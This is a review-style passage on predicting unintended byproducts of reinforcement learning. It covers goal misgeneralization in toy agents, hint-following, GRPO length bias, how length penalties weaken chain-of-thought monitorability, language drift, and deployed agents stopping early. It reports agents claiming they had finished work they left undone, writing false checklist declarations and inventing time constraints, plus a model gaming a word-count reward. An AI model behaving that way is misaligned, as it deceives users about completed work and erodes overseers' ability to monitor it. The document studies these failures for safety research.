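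When the agents returned to a known patch of food, they favoured patches where they had seen more cows, met fewer predators and eaten less often. They also favoured patches they had visited recently. Someone who knew only that food runs out and grows back slowly might well have predicted the opposite. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in a later account also called *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, suggest that recent visits may leave a clearer trace in memory. This is plausible, but so far it is only an after-the-fact explanation.

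The researchers also had not expected the way the agents explored. In each new arena, an agent made a series of loops out from its starting point and back, each in a new direction, until it had covered most of the ground. The reward contained no bonus for exploring, and the team found the loops only by dividing up paths tens of thousands of steps long. The loops may have come from an extra training objective, which was to predict the agent's position relative to its starting point. The researchers report that this objective produced more animal-like behaviour.

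Extrapolating from early training would not have helped much. At first the agents mostly waited near the starting point, but after about 20,000 updates they abruptly began to travel much farther. With their weights frozen, the finished agents behaved consistently in arenas they had never seen, which had new layouts but the same size and rules.

### A place or a direction instead of the goal

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right during training. When they later moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. The agent might have learned to go right, or to go to the wall that stood beside the coin. To find out which, the researchers made the wall passable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far. Yet the part of the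 network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so a forecast of the agent's behaviour based on those estimates would have been wrong.

A little variety in training can prevent this. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. But a maze agent trained to reach cheese in the upper right corner kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

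Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of these agents in about 5,000 mazes where the path to the cheese split from the path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model based on three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for the length of the path, which can be much longer when walls are in the way. The pattern mostly held in more than a dozen other networks trained with different cheese regions. The researchers had to watch the agent in thousands of changed mazes to build this model, because they could not have derived it from the training setup.

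The rarity of exceptions in training is a more general basis for a forecast. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in mazes that usually had the cheese in the top left corner, and varied the share of exceptions from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Under ordinary training, the agents learned to seek the corner unless exceptions made up about 10 per cent of the mazes. When the misleading cue was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1 per cent was enough to keep the agents from learning to seek the dish.

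If scores run from 0 to 1 and exceptions make up a share α of training, a policy that ignores them loses at most α on average. If training stops within ε of the best possible score and α is no larger than ε, a policy that always heads for the corner may score well enough to remain when training stops. Similarly, if skipping a slow test suite spoils only 1 per cent of a coding agent's training jobs, an agent that always skips it can come within one percentage point of the best success rate. The theorem shows that such a result is possible, but not that the agent will learn that policy instead of another that scores equally well.

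The researchers also tried a remedy based on regret, which is the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score. Their training methods kept selecting mazes where the agent's regret seemed high, so the exceptions came up more often. In the corner task with 1 per cent exceptions, all of these methods taught the agent to find the cheese. In the keys-and-chests task, one method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret poorly. When training contains no exceptions, a method that can only replay existing mazes has none to select.

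### How the corner policy comes and goes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues mostly compared finished agents. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) followed the policy during training. They used an open 11 by 11 grid, which was small enough to calculate the exact regret of any policy. The cheese was in a random square in a fraction α of episodes and in the top left corner in the rest.

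If the cheese is always in the corner, the mouse learns only to go there. If the cheese is always placed at random, the corner has no special role. When training mixed the two, the mouse typically moved through three policies, changing rapidly from one to the next. The last column of the table gives each policy's estimated complexity, averaged over 25 runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98.

| Policy | What the mouse does | Complexity |
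|---|---|---|
| Drift | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| Corner | Heads for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 |
| Cheese | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

A mouse that follows the corner policy, moving up and left, also finds any cheese that lies in that direction, which is the case for about 29 per cent of random placements. With α = 0.6, the cheese is in the corner in 40 per cent of episodes and placed at random in the rest, so the mouse succeeds in a little over 57 per cent of all episodes.

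The discount factor also affected the route. A drifting mouse eventually gets to the corner, but once it reaches the top row it wastes half its moves pushing against the wall. The corner policy does better partly because it is faster, and speed matters less when γ is close to 1. Elliott and colleagues trained agents in 12 settings, with α from 0.4 to 0.7 and γ from 0.97 to 0.99, using 14 or 15 random seeds for each. Agents with higher discount factors took longer to reach the corner policy. With γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, they went straight from drifting to seeking the cheese. In this task, a stronger preference for early reward made a period of corner-seeking more likely.

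In all 12 settings, at least 40 per cent of episodes had a random goal, far above the 10 per cent that was enough in the earlier mazes. Many agents nevertheless spent a long time at the corner policy, and a developer who stopped training then would have deployed a corner-seeker. So a forecast based on the share of exceptions also needs to say how long training will last. (The two studies used different training algorithms, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable.)

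The complexity measure comes from a theory about an idealised learner that spreads its belief over all possible settings of the network and revises it after every episode. For the settings near a given policy, the theory assigns a score of roughly

F = nG + λ ln n

where n is the number of episodes seen, G is the policy's regret and λ is its complexity, called the local learning coefficient. The learner favours the policy with the lowest F. Roughly speaking, λ is low when many nearby settings of the network do almost equally well. Since n grows faster than ln n, a simple policy with high regret can be ahead early on and then lose to a more complex policy with low regret. The lead changes when n/ln n equals the difference in complexity divided by the difference in regret.

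Suppose the cheese policy's complexity is 200 higher than the corner policy's and its regret is 0.3 lower. The idealised learner then switches after about 5,800 episodes. If random goals were half as common, the difference in regret would also halve, because the two policies do equally well when the cheese is in the corner. The learner would then switch after about 12,600 episodes.

The researchers predicted from this theory that real training would move between plateaus and that λ would rise at each jump. Others had already seen plateaus in reinforcement learning, so the rise in λ was the riskier prediction, and it came true. But λ also drifted down late in training while the policy stayed almost the same, so a change in λ does not necessarily mean a change in behaviour.

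In forecasting byproducts, the measure is mainly useful for predicting the order in which policies appear. Given two known candidates, the simpler one should appear first, even if it gets less reward. The theory doesn't identify the candidates, and the researchers estimated λ from networks that had already learned each policy. It might be possible to train a network to imitate each candidate beforehand and measure its complexity. Even so, nobody has worked out exactly how the idealised learner relates to gradient descent.

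The most precise result about timing makes no use of λ. In runs that reached the corner policy, the number of updates needed to get there was close to

−180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

with an error of at most 9.1 per cent. The researchers fitted this formula to the same runs that it describes, so it is not yet a successful forecast. It would be easy to test, though, because it needs only two numbers from the training setup. For α = 0.5 and γ = 0.985, which was not among the 12 settings, it gives about 1,170 updates.

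### What small agents cannot show about language models

Experiments with small agents can disprove general claims. CoinRun shows that a correct reward does not guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal, and the hopping robot shows that training on short episodes does not always produce an agent that stops early. These experiments are less useful for estimating how common a disposition will be in language models. Even between two similar mazes, the share of exceptions needed to prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal differed by a factor of ten.

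The agents in these experiments also learned their behaviour almost entirely from the task they were trained on. A language model brings habits from pretraining, so we can't use a mouse's preference for corners to predict which shortcut the model will prefer. The results on discounting also apply poorly to language models, because they are usually trained with a discount factor of 1.

The largest difference from a language model may be that the mouse can't understand explanations. An experimenter can move the cheese, but can't tell the mouse that the corner no longer matters or that it can take as long as it likes.

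## Training experiments with language models

Soubki and colleagues looked for trait hitchhiking in real training runs. They rewarded a small language model only for correct arithmetic and measured whether it also learned to follow wrong hints in its prompt.

### Following wrong hints

The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an open model with half a billion parameters. It answered questions such as (36 + 22) × 6 by choosing one of four options. In five conditions, each prompt included a hint from a user, and the hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. A sixth condition, the control, had no hints. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, each with a different random seed. Within a seed, every condition used the same questions in the same order.

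The test for hint-following used 512 other questions, each paired with two different wrong hints. The score is how often the model chose a wrong option when the hint recommended it, minus how often it chose that same option when the hint recommended the other one. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and a model that always copies them scores 1. Ordinary arithmetic mistakes cancel out because the model makes them under either hint.

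| Hints in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3 |
| Right 10% of the time | 0 of 3 |
| Right 25% of the time | 0 of 3 |
| Right 50% of the time | 1 of 3 |
| Right 75% of the time | 2 of 3 |
| Right 90% of the time | 2 of 3 |

The models in the control condition got 99 per cent of the test questions right when the prompt contained no hint. So the model could learn the arithmetic and did not need hints to earn the reward.

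The Price equation accounted for almost all of the spread of hint-following. After each update, the researchers took answers sampled from the old model and calculated how much more or less likely the new model was to give them. The resulting covariances summed to within 0.016 of the directly measured change. That figure averages three seeds, so errors in opposite directions could partly cancel, but it is small on a scale where full copying is 1.

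A developer could have forecast part of the table from the setup. With four options, a hint that is right 25 per cent of the time is no better than a random guess. More generally, copying a hint earns an average reward of p, the hint's accuracy, while working out the answer earns q, the model's own accuracy, so copying is better only while p is greater than q. As the model learns arithmetic, q approaches 0.99, and copying even a hint with 90 per cent accuracy then earns less than working out the answer.

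A run might never get that far if copying takes over first. Once all eight answers to a prompt copy the same hint, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. This would explain why runs under the same condition ended so differently, though it is only a conjecture. If it is right, chance early in training determines whether copying takes over in setups that allow it.

The same calculation shows that hint-following is only partly a byproduct, because copying a correct hint can itself earn the reward, whereas skipping a test suite does nothing to fix a bug. The model resembles the CoinRun agent, which learned to run right because the coin had always been on the right.

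### Features inside the network

Soubki and colleagues also tracked traits that are not visible in a model's output. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and examined it with a sparse autoencoder. This tool splits a network's internal activity into thousands of features, each active on only some text.

The researchers chose 15 of 32,768 features before training began. Five had the strongest positive correlation with correct answers, at about 0.26, five had the strongest negative correlation, at about −0.38, and five had almost no correlation. The researchers read the features at layer 12 of the network and trained only the layers after it. A given text therefore produced the same feature values throughout training, which made the transmission term of the Price equation zero.

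Over 20 updates in each of three runs, the estimated changes correlated with the measured ones at 0.98. The slope was 1.02, so the estimates were about the right size on average. The features levelled off after three to five updates, while the share of correct answers kept rising. A developer who assumed that the features would keep growing with accuracy would have overestimated them.

This is good evidence for the accounting method but weak evidence about dispositions, because no one needed to know what the 15 features represent to run the experiment. Developers would also rarely want to freeze half of a network to keep a measurement stable.

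### Forecasting from the starting checkpoint

The strongest forecasting result so far for language models is the Beam engineers' forecast from the SFT checkpoint. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the equation behind the forecast, which calculates a behaviour's growth rate from its frequency and its advantage under the reward.

Let π be the share of answers in a group that show the behaviour. Let g be how much higher those answers score on average than the others, in standard deviations of the group's rewards. Advantages in a group average to zero, so answers with the behaviour have an average advantage of g(1 − π) and the others have an average advantage of −gπ.

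GRPO changes the log-weight of each kind of answer (the logarithm of its probability before normalisation) in proportion to its share times its average advantage. The behaviour therefore gains κη·gπ(1 − π) per batch, where κη is a constant for the speed of learning, and the alternative loses the same amount. The difference between the two log-weights is the behaviour's log-odds, L = ln(π/(1 − π)), so

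dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

where t counts batches. A behaviour grows if g is positive, shrinks if g is negative and stays where it is if g is zero. It also changes slowly when it is very rare or nearly universal. If g stays constant, a behaviour that starts at 1 per cent takes about eight times as long to reach 50 per cent as one that starts at 10 per cent.

The engineers fitted only κη and measured the other quantities at the start. A companion equation, dR/dt = κησ_R, uses σ_R, the standard deviation of rewards within groups, to predict how fast the reward rises. This equation produced the correlation of 0.79 across 318 runs, compared with 0.46 for the simpler baseline. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line fit would explain about 62 per cent of the variation using the equation's predictions and about 21 per cent using the baseline's.

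For misbehaviours, the engineers reported success only at predicting the direction of change. The coding example suggests why direction may be easier to predict than size. The agent skips the test suite in 40 per cent of attempts. It fixes the bug in 75 per cent of those attempts and 33 per cent of the rest, so g is about 0.83. If g keeps that value, skipping rises towards 100 per cent. But skipping does not cause the fixes, so g can fall towards zero as the agent learns to fix every bug, and skipping might level off at 60 per cent. For byproducts in particular, a forecast that holds g at its starting value could get the size of the change badly wrong even if it gets the direction right.

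Several surprises in Beam's development also fall outside what these equations can handle:

- When the engineers rewrote the SFT reasoning examples to be shorter and less formulaic, the starting scores for conversation did not change, but the scores then rose much faster under the same reinforcement learning. If the rewrite increased the spread of rewards, measurements at the start could have captured the difference. If it changed κη, a constant fitted on an earlier run would have been wrong.
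- The unnecessary follow-up questions spread from tasks that required questions to ordinary conversations. The equation describes competition among answers to the same kind of prompt and has no term for habits that carry over from elsewhere.
- Under an early version of the training recipe, conversation quality peaked and then collapsed as the model exploited the network that graded it. The reward equation has no term for a growing gap between reward and quality.

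Reinforcement cannot strengthen a behaviour that never appears, and it may fail to strengthen one that appears too rarely. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models chose between a key, which usually worked, and a hammer, which was sometimes the better choice. When 1 in 23 decisions in the models' earlier training text showed a switch to the hammer, the models learned to switch in 9 of 10 runs with small groups. When the switch was rarer, reinforcement learning reduced its already low probability by between a quarter and a half.

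According to the growth equation, a rare behaviour that scores better should still become more common, however slowly. But the equation describes an average over all the groups that training might sample. A real run samples only some of them, and an action that appears in none of the sampled groups can't receive an advantage.

The outcomes also varied from run to run. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, the model learned none of nine rules in 138 of 210 runs, all nine in 53, and some but not all in only 19. Which runs succeeded seemed to depend on chance, so a developer who knew the starting frequency could still predict only the odds of success.

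### Why GRPO can lengthen wrong answers

Some training pressures come from how the update is calculated, so a developer who looks only at the reward will miss them. GRPO gives each answer one advantage and divides it by the number of tokens in the answer. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token receives −0.01 when the answer is 100 tokens long, but only −0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages the longer wrong answer less per token. It also encourages a short right answer more per token than a long one.

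In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias. They also found the same division by length in all five open-source implementations of PPO they checked, although the formula for PPO, an older method, does not include it. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where every stretch of text has the same fixed length, so dividing by length affects every example equally.

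To test the effect, Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with a corrected version called Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. Under GRPO they kept growing after the rise in reward had slowed, and wrong answers on test problems were much longer than under Dr. GRPO. Many researchers had taken growing answers in such training as a sign that models were learning to reflect on their work, but Liu and colleagues showed that the loss function could be part of the reason. The experiment does not isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO removes both that division and the division of the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards.

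Other evidence supports the direction of the effect. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it trained on both right and wrong answers than when it trained on right answers alone. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that GRPO favours shorter output if it trains only on right answers and longer output if it trains only on wrong ones.

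In ordinary training the two effects can cancel. Suppose a group contains four answers of 100 tokens and four of 1,000, and half of each length are right. The right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Among the short answers, two contributions of +0.01 per token cancel two of −0.01. The long answers' contributions are a tenth of the size and also cancel, so the group does not favour long answers overall. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) also argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO because right and wrong answers roughly balance. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a related method that compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens.

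The choice of tasks can also affect answer length. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that a model training on hard problems produces more wrong answers, so its answers tend to lengthen until it can solve most of the problems. But the advantages in each group still add up to zero, so a large number of wrong answers can't explain the lengthening on its own. Another factor must contribute. For example, the model might write in a distinct way when it doesn't know how to solve a problem, and the weak penalty on long answers would leave that habit in place.

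A developer who knows the loss function and the difficulty of the tasks can at least predict, and then test, that hard tasks will lengthen wrong answers more under GRPO than under Dr. GRPO. The size of the effect is harder to predict because the tasks themselves influence length. During the main reinforcement learning run for Beam's agentic skills, the median length varied by at most a third within each phase of training and shifted more when the engineers switched to longer tasks.

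### Longer work by agents

Transcript length is a poor measure of how much a tool-using agent writes. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the transcripts of an agent trained to search for information grew from 53,700 to 62,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, but the part the agent wrote grew only from 9,100 to 10,100. Nearly 90 per cent of the growth was text returned by its tools. If this became a resource habit, it would be a habit of retrieving more rather than reasoning longer, and a penalty on the agent's own tokens would do little to reduce it.

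*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports broader changes in an agent trained on programming tasks. After reinforcement learning, the agent reasoned more, called more tools and corrected itself more often. Tool errors per transcript rose 48 per cent, from 5.9 to 8.8. The agent may not have become more careless, since its error rate per call would be unchanged if it also made 48 per cent more calls.

*OpenThoughts-Agent* attributes the agent's expanded work to tasks that were hard to improve on, which made working more thoroughly the main way to gain reward. The average reward stayed between about 0.47 and 0.51 while conversations grew longer, until the agent overdid the extra work. This explanation fits the pattern, but it came after the run, and it has to allow for the 8 of 30 comparisons in which the trained agent used fewer tool calls or produced a shorter transcript. A developer could test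 it by training the same agent on easier tasks, where extra effort should gain less reward and the agent should expand its work less.

### What length penalties change besides length

Developers also deliberately train models to change the length of their output, which may have side effects. People and other models check what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. A common worry is that a length penalty might remove the parts they need.

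Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested this by training three open models on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. They used three different methods of controlling answer length. ThinkPrune cuts off every answer at a fixed length before grading it. L1, also called LCPO, penalises answers that are longer or shorter than a target length given in the prompt. A group length penalty (GLP) compares answers to the same problem and gives a bonus to shorter correct ones.

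They measured faithfulness by asking how well the reasoning helps an observer predict the model's behaviour. Other models saw its answer to one case and guessed its answer to a similar case, first without and then with its reasoning. If a is their accuracy, the score is

(a_with − a_without) / (1 − a_without)

An increase from 60 to 76 per cent, for example, gives a score of 0.16/0.40, or 40 per cent. The cases were mostly predictions about people, such as whether a patient had diabetes, and were unrelated to the mathematics in training.

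| Model and method | Reasoning shortened by | Faithfulness before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B with L1 | about 70% | 38.4% to about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B with GLP | 75% | 32.7% to 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B with GLP | 65% | 29.8% to 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B with ThinkPrune | 42% | No reduction |
| Olmo3-7B with ThinkPrune | 29% | No reduction |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the models answered less consistently when given the same case several times, which no explanation could make up for. Across the settings, the change in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency and at only 0.46 with the change in length.

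In the diabetes cases, Olmo initially predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1 per cent of the others. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes in 91 per cent of samples for patients with glucose in the diabetic range, about half for those with borderline glucose and a quarter for those with normal glucose. It still described glucose as the main risk factor in its reasoning, but its answers no longer reliably matched the patient's glucose level.

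Nothing in the reward favoured inconsistent predictions about diabetes, so this is a good candidate for a byproduct. A developer who knew only that the reward included a length penalty would have struggled to forecast it, because consistency rose on some other tasks. When Qwen3-4B predicted which customers would respond to bank marketing, L1 training raised its consistency from about 75 per cent to between 83 and 85 per cent.

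Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested monitorability, here meaning whether a monitor that reads only the reasoning can detect that something in the prompt changed the answer. When the model shifted its answer towards a user's political or personal views, even very short reasoning usually revealed this. No trained model's monitorability score was more than 0.08 below that of the model it was trained from.

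The result was different for medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a statement that most colleagues believed a particular wrong answer. With a target of 512 tokens, the monitor's score fell by more than 0.2 for all three models. Among Qwen3-8B's responses that gave the cued answer, the share in which the monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue rose from 6 to 40 per cent. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as confirming a conclusion it had reached on medical grounds.

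The drop depended more on how much training had shortened the reasoning than on its final length. Olmo with the 512-token target produced longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B after ThinkPrune, but the monitor scored 0.49 on Olmo and 0.83 on Qwen. A rule such as "reasoning must have at least 500 tokens" would therefore be a poor safeguard. A developer would do better to compare each model with its checkpoint from before the penalty.

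These results partly confirm an earlier forecast. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, Kaufmann and colleagues had predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability, and had confirmed this on toy tasks. On more realistic tasks, the loss was mostly small unless the compression was severe. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment in which MacDermott and colleagues found no consistent effect from a penalty on word count. But some of the models in that experiment learned to exploit the reward by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a simple word counter would undercount it.

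The experiments also give some evidence that brevity can become a resource habit. The training used only mathematics, but all three methods also shortened reasoning on a general knowledge test. This resembles the persistence found in *Implicit Compression Regularization*, where the model had no indication that the penalty had been removed.

L1 allows a stronger test because the prompt includes the token budget. When prompted for 3,000 tokens on the prediction tasks, Olmo wrote only about 1,000. Its faithfulness was still 18 points below the original model's, so a larger stated budget did not restore it. Olmo may have failed to apply the target outside mathematics, but users would still have a model that writes less than instructed.

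Training a model with different budgets may prevent some of this. Beam's engineers trained it with a length penalty and varied a setting for how much effort it should spend. The finished model solved more software tasks than the SFT checkpoint at similar lengths, and its success rate continued to rise when the setting allowed more reasoning. A resource habit would take away this flexibility. The engineers measured it on the kinds of tasks and instructions used in training, so the result doesn't show how the model would respond to a user who writes in plain words that time no longer matters.

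### Language drift

Training can change the language of a model's reasoning as well as its length. Language drift is the movement of a model's text away from ordinary human language during training. Users of Anthropic's Claude models have noticed a clipped style that is sometimes hard to understand, such as "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. Some models write reasoning that people cannot follow at all.

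Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied it both mathematically and by experiment. They treat human language as a probability distribution P over pairs of a reasoning text and an answer, given a prompt. A model's drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from P to the model's own distribution π, averaged over prompts:

Drift(π) = average over prompts of Σ P · ln(P/π)

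The sum is over all possible pairs. Drift is zero if the model writes what people would write, with the same frequencies. It becomes large if the model almost never writes something that people sometimes write.

Their three theorems can be put in words as follows:

- Reinforcement learning on final answers permits unlimited drift. A model can improve its answers while its reasoning moves as far from human language as one likes, because the reward ignores the reasoning.
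- Supervised fine-tuning permits only limited drift. As long as the model's fit to the example texts does not get worse, its distance from human language stays below some fixed bound.
- A limit on drift is also a limit on reward. Whatever limit a developer sets, some model just beyond it could earn more.

The proof of the first theorem uses a model that always gives the best answer but precedes it with the reasoning text that people would be least likely to write. This model is blended into the starting model in increasing proportions. The average reward never falls, so the sequence counts as a training run by the paper's definition, and drift grows without limit. The proof shows that such a path exists, but not whether gradient descent would ever take it. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular SFT run may drift further than a particular reinforcement learning run.

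The proof of the third theorem works even if the reasoning text does not change, although the theorem appears to force a choice between capable models and readable ones. The reward is highest when the model always gives the best answer, whereas people give every possible answer at least occasionally. If there is any mistake that people sometimes make and the model never does, the formula gives infinite drift.

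Suppose people solve a problem clearly but miscopy the result into the answer line 10 per cent of the time. A model writes the same reasoning at the same frequencies but makes fewer copying errors.

| Model's rate of copying errors | Drift |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.14 |
| 0.1% | 0.37 |
| 0.0001% | 1.06 |

Drift grows without limit as the errors disappear, but the reasoning stays as readable as before, so a monitor would have no difficulty with this model.

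Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that such a change still counts. They point to problems that people usually get wrong. If a model keeps the usual mistaken reasoning but follows it with correct answers, the words must have come to mean something else. This is fair for that case, but a model could also replace the mistaken reasoning with a correct solution in plain English. The formula would count this as drift too, because people rarely write that solution. So the theorems show that answer-based rewards allow reasoning to become illegible, but they do not prove that it must.

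Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on GSM8K to find out when drift happens. They expected drift when a task requires new behaviour, and little drift when the model only has to use abilities it already has. They trained each model by SFT and by reinforcement learning, with five seeds per method, for a total of 30 runs.

Nobody can compute the distance to human language, so they measured legibility instead. They cut each reasoning text off at ten points and had three other models guess the final answer from each fragment, without seeing the question. The last column of the table compares checkpoints of similar accuracy, and a negative number there means that the reasoning was easier to follow after SFT than after reinforcement learning.

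| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After SFT | Legibility difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.01 |

Untrained models often went on to invent further questions after answering. The official score counted only the last answer, so the accuracy before training counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was right. Qwen began at 20 per cent by the official score, so about two thirds of its improvement could come from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more, and only they became less legible under reinforcement learning than under SFT.

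The pattern matches the researchers' prediction, but three models are too few to confirm it. Qwen differs from the other two in its pretraining as well as in how new the task was to it. The experiment also compares models trained with reinforcement learning to models trained with SFT, not to the models before training. SFT taught the models to imitate tidy worked solutions, so part of the gap may come from SFT making their reasoning clearer. A reader may also fail to guess an answer because the reasoning is bad, even if the language is ordinary. In one text, for example, Llama confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it.

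A cleaner test would start with one model and vary only how new the task is to it. The researchers could first fine-tune some copies on related problems, then give all copies the same reinforcement learning and compare each with its own starting point.

Drift also appears to be hard to predict in detail. Sullivan and Koller had models from different seeds read one another's reasoning. The Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning did worse than those trained by SFT, so Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifted in its own direction. If so, a developer may be able to predict that drift is likely on a new kind of task, but not what the new language will look like, and a model trained on the same data from a different seed could be an unreliable monitor.

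The experiments on GSM8K did not test whether making a model's reasoning more readable lowers its performance in practice. Sullivan and Koller cite one relevant case, DeepSeek-R1. Its developers found that the model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and when they added a reward for keeping to one language, readability improved but performance fell.

Over the main training run of Beam, a much larger model, the model became much better at predicting the text of its own final answers. Average surprise per answer token fell from 0.25 to 0.06 nats (a unit of information), while average surprise per reasoning token rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.69. This fits the idea that the reward constrains answers more tightly than reasoning. But the mix of tasks changed five times during the run, and text that is hard for a model to predict may still be easy for a person to read.

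## What has been observed in deployed language model agents

People who use language model agents at work often give them much longer jobs than researchers do in experiments, so they see habits that don't appear in short tests. But these users rarely know how the developer trained the agent, which makes it hard to say where a habit came from.

### Agents that stop early

Ryan Greenblatt describes one such habit in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026). He gave large tasks to two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and told them to work thoroughly and without supervision. Opus 4.5 regularly left out parts of the work but reported that it had finished, and Opus 4.6 did so less often.

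Greenblatt told the agent to overcome its bias towards stopping early, but it often ignored this instruction. He then set up a program that let the agent exit only after it wrote a sentence declaring that it had gone through an entire checklist, and it sometimes wrote the sentence when it had not. When a second AI pointed out missing work, the agent cited time constraints that did not exist. If it had a budget, it used the budget as an excuse.

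When Greenblatt asked the agent whether it had followed all of its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. This helps distinguish early stopping from an honest mistake. In another case, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find every place where a large program might leak data between requests. The agent wrote some search scripts, got an empty result and reported that there were no such places, although the developer had given it an example that the scripts should have found. That agent may have trusted its faulty scripts.

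Greenblatt's account comes from personal experience and gives no rates. He notes that his tasks were unusually hard and their results hard to check.

### Behaviour near the context limit

A long job can fill a model's context window, the limited number of tokens it can take in at once. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 change its behaviour when it estimated that its window was nearly full. The model summarised its work, made quicker decisions, and sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished. It did this even when it had plenty of room, because its estimates of how many tokens it had left were very precise but consistently too low.

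Cognition then enabled a context window of 1 million tokens but capped the agent's use at 200,000, and the shortcuts stopped. The agent could not use the extra space, so the change must have come from its estimate of how much space it had. By this test, Sonnet 4.5 was applying a reasonable rule, to wrap up when space is short, to a bad estimate, rather than following a fixed habit in how it used resources.

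The rule did persist under compaction. Many harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent) use compaction to replace the earlier part of a conversation with a summary so that the agent can continue. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 still wrapped up early with compaction, so its engineers had to clear the context window completely and give the job to a fresh agent with notes on the remaining work.

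Even then, stopping may have been sensible if compaction didn't help the agent. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored 43 per cent on BrowseComp, a web search test, regardless of its compaction budget. BrowseComp covers only one kind of task, but the result suggests that a tester should check whether continuing would help before calling early stopping irrational.

*Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025) reported that Sonnet 4.5, the model that wrapped up tasks early, raised Devin's overall test scores by 12 per cent. A developer who chose between models by their scores would therefore have kept it.

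Reports conflict on whether the next model, Opus 4.5, behaved the same way. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the behaviour was gone when engineers ran Opus 4.5 in the same harness, but Greenblatt often saw the model finish just before its context window ran out. The way the work was divided may explain the difference, because Anthropic's harness gave the agent one feature of an application at a time, and Greenblatt found that splitting tasks up made agents more likely to complete them.

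### Rival explanations for early stopping

Greenblatt and others have proposed several causes, and more than one may contribute. A penalty on length, time or cost is an obvious candidate, since length penalties also shorten a model's reasoning on tasks outside its training. The effect could be strongest on tasks where progress is hard to measure, because further work adds little to the score, even if the user would gladly pay for it.

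The context limit could have a similar effect. If the training harness had no compaction and ended an attempt when the window was full, agents earned reward only if they wrapped up before then. They might then wrap up as the window fills even in harnesses where they could continue. In *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, Kellogg (2025) guessed instead that Anthropic had trained Claude Code's practices, including compaction, into Sonnet 4.5. In that case, the model would have practiced writing its summaries during training.

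An agent could also stop early without any bias towards stopping, because one wrong decision to stop ends the job, while a wrong decision to continue only wastes a little time. Suppose an agent checks whether it is done up to 50 times per job, and each check has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is. It then stops early in 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent, of its jobs. If stopping required at least two of three copies to agree, and their errors were independent, it would stop early in about 6 per cent.

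Developers also train agents not to get stuck in loops, and this training could make them averse to anything that resembles being stuck. Greenblatt has seen agents stop after a stretch without progress, although they made more progress when he had them continue.

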